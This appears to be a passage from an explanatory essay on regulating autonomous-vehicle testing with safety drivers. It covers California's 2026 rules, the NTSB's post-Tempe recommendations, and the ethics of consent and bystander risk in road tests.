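The states therefore decide most of what a tester must do. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, some of which take effect in stages. Companies must test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply to offer a commercial service. Cars must complete 50,000 miles in each test phase and heavy vehicles 500,000, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

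Tests over those distances can expose common faults but reveal little about injury rates. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury is consistent with a rate as high as one every 17,000 miles. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* puts the rate for ordinary motorists at about one injury crash every 2 million miles.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* requires the safety driver to sit in the driver's seat, so Tesla could not have used its Austin arrangement, with a monitor in the passenger seat, for this phase of testing. Drivers must have held a valid licence for three years, with no more than one penalty point and no conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years. They must not have caused a crash that injured or killed someone. Their training must cover recovery from hazardous situations and match their experience to the maturity of the system.

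The regulations require the driver to have "situational awareness" or to be monitoring the vehicle and able to take control immediately. Despite the "or", awareness alone is not enough, because California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes monitoring the road, the vehicle and the automated system as essential and says that the driver must be able to take over at once.

The sections on safety drivers don't limit shift length for those who test cars, and don't require a second person or a camera. Drivers of heavy trucks must obey the usual limits on working hours. Companies that use remote drivers must explain how they will prevent fatigue, but these sections don't require the same for a safety driver who sits in a test car all day.

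Every applicant must also describe its safety case, including any changes that affect the original vehicle's safety features. The department may consult outside experts. It asks applicants to describe their evidence rather than submit all of it, because it thinks the full evidence could be too technical and voluminous. The core elements listed in the regulations do not include how quickly or reliably safety drivers take over.

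California has also abolished the disengagement reports that outsiders used to rank companies. The California DMV concluded that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, partly because they included precautionary takeovers. Companies must now report hard braking, miles driven, and takeovers that follow a malfunction or a decline in the automated system's performance. The mileage will make crash rates easier to calculate. But the new takeover category may miss silent failures, which only a safety driver can catch. In these cases, the software works as its engineers intended but misjudges a pedestrian.

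The rules also opened California to automated trucks. The Teamsters union sued the department over this in August 2026 (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026). Days later, the department issued its first truck-testing permits, to Aurora and Kodiak (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026). Robotaxi operators must separately satisfy the state's Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements did not change (Covington, *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment*, 2026).

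In Britain, a company testing with a safety driver works under ordinary traffic law and the government's code of practice. According to TRL's summary, the code's key requirements in 2019 were a driver "ready, able, and willing" to resume control, a roadworthy vehicle and insurance. Even then, the driver was allowed to be outside the vehicle. The government revised the requirements for safety drivers in June 2026, a month after its separate permit scheme for driverless passenger services began.

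Since 2021, Section 1i of Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed prototypes on public roads only with a test permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority and under constant monitoring. A driver must monitor automated functions, and a technical supervisor must be on site to monitor fully autonomous ones.

### What happened to the Tempe recommendations

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB asked federal and state authorities to check how companies were managing risk before their cars went onto the road. It can only recommend changes, not order them. NTSB (2019) sets out the requests in letters to each recipient, and the agency's later web pages record what became of them:

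| Recipient | Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require testers to submit a safety self-assessment | Open, unacceptable response |
| NHTSA | Evaluate the assessments, including how companies monitor the driver's attention | Open, unacceptable response |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for crashes and inattentive operators | Open, awaiting response |
| Arizona | Have experts evaluate applications before granting permits | Open, awaiting response |
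| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell other states about the crash and encourage them to do the same as Arizona | Closed December 2020 |
| Uber | Complete its safety management system | Closed April 2024 |

The four open recommendations were still open in April 2026, more than six years after the letters. The closing dates come from the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. Closing a recommendation does not necessarily mean that the recipient carried it out, and another developer had acquired Uber's automated-driving division by then.

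NHTSA (2020) refused to make the assessments compulsory. It argued that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information, and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest route to transparency and safety. It asked the NTSB to classify this as an acceptable response, but the NTSB did not do so.

By November 2019, 16 manufacturers had submitted voluntary assessments. Ensar Becic, an NTSB investigator, said that some of the assessments "read like marketing brochures", as quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019). Jennifer Homendy, a member of the NTSB's board, accused NHTSA of putting technology before saving lives. The NTSB raised the issue again in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021). TTD, the federation of American transport unions, later complained that NHTSA had ignored many of the NTSB's recommendations in its 2025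 proposal.

NHTSA was right that the industry had no agreed way to judge these assessments. The California DMV also accepts that no single safety standard covers automated driving, so it requires each company to explain which standards and methods it used, which gives officials something to question. NHTSA could have done the same. Even in an imperfect review, officials might have asked Uber why one person was doing a job it had previously given to two.

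### Consent, withdrawal and deception

University researchers usually need an ethics committee's approval before asking volunteers to walk in front of a car. In the United States, most of these committees follow federal regulations called the Common Rule. The committees check that the researchers have minimised the risks to participants, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, and that participants will give informed consent and be free to withdraw without penalty.

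The right to withdraw protects volunteers less in a road-crossing study than in a questionnaire. A volunteer can refuse the next run, but withdrawing consent when the car is 8 metres away does not remove the danger. Researchers therefore have to explain the risks beforehand and make it easy to stop between runs. Some volunteers may find it awkward to refuse, particularly the friends and relatives of staff who took part at Alcalá.

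Researchers may also need to hide information from participants, because people who know that a car will always stop have no reason to judge whether it will. The danger depends on what the researchers hide. Telling people that a car would stop when it might not would put them at risk. The Alcalá team instead let volunteers believe that the car might not brake, which encouraged caution. Chang and colleagues told participants that a robotaxi was unmanned although it had a safety driver, which gave them less reason to rely on a human to intervene.

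Even a cautious deception can leave people with a false impression, as the Alcalá volunteers' increased confidence suggests. A good debriefing would explain, before the volunteers left and could encounter a robotaxi, that the car had braked at a programmed point.

The Common Rule lets a committee approve incomplete disclosure if, among other conditions, the study involves no more than minimal risk and could not practicably be done otherwise. Minimal risk means roughly the risk of everyday life, which includes crossing roads. To decide that a test car is no more dangerous than ordinary traffic, the committee has to know how reliably the car brakes and how often its safety driver would miss a failure. A clean record as short as Alcalá's cannot establish either. The committee needs braking distances, brake test results and, if the study relies on the driver taking over, evidence from staged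 failures.

### Bystanders and the case for testing among them

Ethics review usually covers only the people researchers are studying. Under the Common Rule, a person becomes a research subject when an investigator obtains information about them through interaction with them, or uses private information that identifies them. A pedestrian who passes a test car often meets neither condition. The rule also applies mainly to research that federal agencies conduct or fund, so a company testing its own product with its own money can normally do so without ethics review.

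FiveAI's plans treated passengers and pedestrians differently. Passengers had to attend a safety briefing before their ride. The car carried the company's name, but the stickers describing it as self-driving were on the rear bumper, where a pedestrian about to cross in front could not read them.

University researchers who film passers-by come closer to meeting the definition. Posting a sign, as the Waterloo team did, is better than saying nothing, as the Carlos III team did, but people who read the sign only after reaching the road have little chance to refuse to be filmed.

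The objection to testing in traffic is that the company is running an experiment on everyone nearby. The company chooses the risk and expects to profit from the results, while a pedestrian can avoid taking part only by staying off the street. Brad Templeton asks in *Safety Drivers for Robocars* whether members of the public are guinea pigs against their will. In a comment on the essay, Michael DeKort calls such testing "needlessly dangerous" because developers would have to repeat thousands of accident scenarios in traffic, and he argues that proper simulation could replace at least 99.99% of the work.

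Templeton replies that society accepts the risk from learner drivers for a smaller return, since a lesson improves one teenager's driving while a correction to a test car's software can improve the whole fleet. He also argues that simulators in 2018 could not reproduce radar and other sensors accurately enough, and that nobody would trust a car without a good record on real roads. The sensor argument may weaken as simulators improve, but the argument about trust would remain, because a simulator can include only the hazards that its makers have thought of or recorded.

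Nobody asks a pedestrian's permission before a driving lesson, so individual consent cannot be a condition for every risk on the road. But legislators have approved driving lessons on everyone's behalf, and most of the people who bear the risks were once learners or rely on others who were. A company that tests a robotaxi, by contrast, imposes risk for commercial reasons. As Templeton concedes, it also has a budget in the billions and can afford safer alternatives where they exist.

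Expected benefits are a stronger reply, since Waymo's safety drivers helped make its driverless record possible. But those benefits justify only the risk needed to obtain them. Uber could have developed a safer car without switching off the Volvo's automatic braking or leaving its videos unwatched, so the prospect of saving lives later cannot excuse those decisions.

Bystanders cannot consent individually, so a public authority has to decide for them, and it can do so responsibly only if it sees the evidence. A useful application would report how drivers performed in staged failures, how much time they have to react at each permitted speed, and which further precautions the company rejected. The authority could publish the results so that residents of a place like Croydon could judge how well safety drivers perform, as well as what they are supposed to do.
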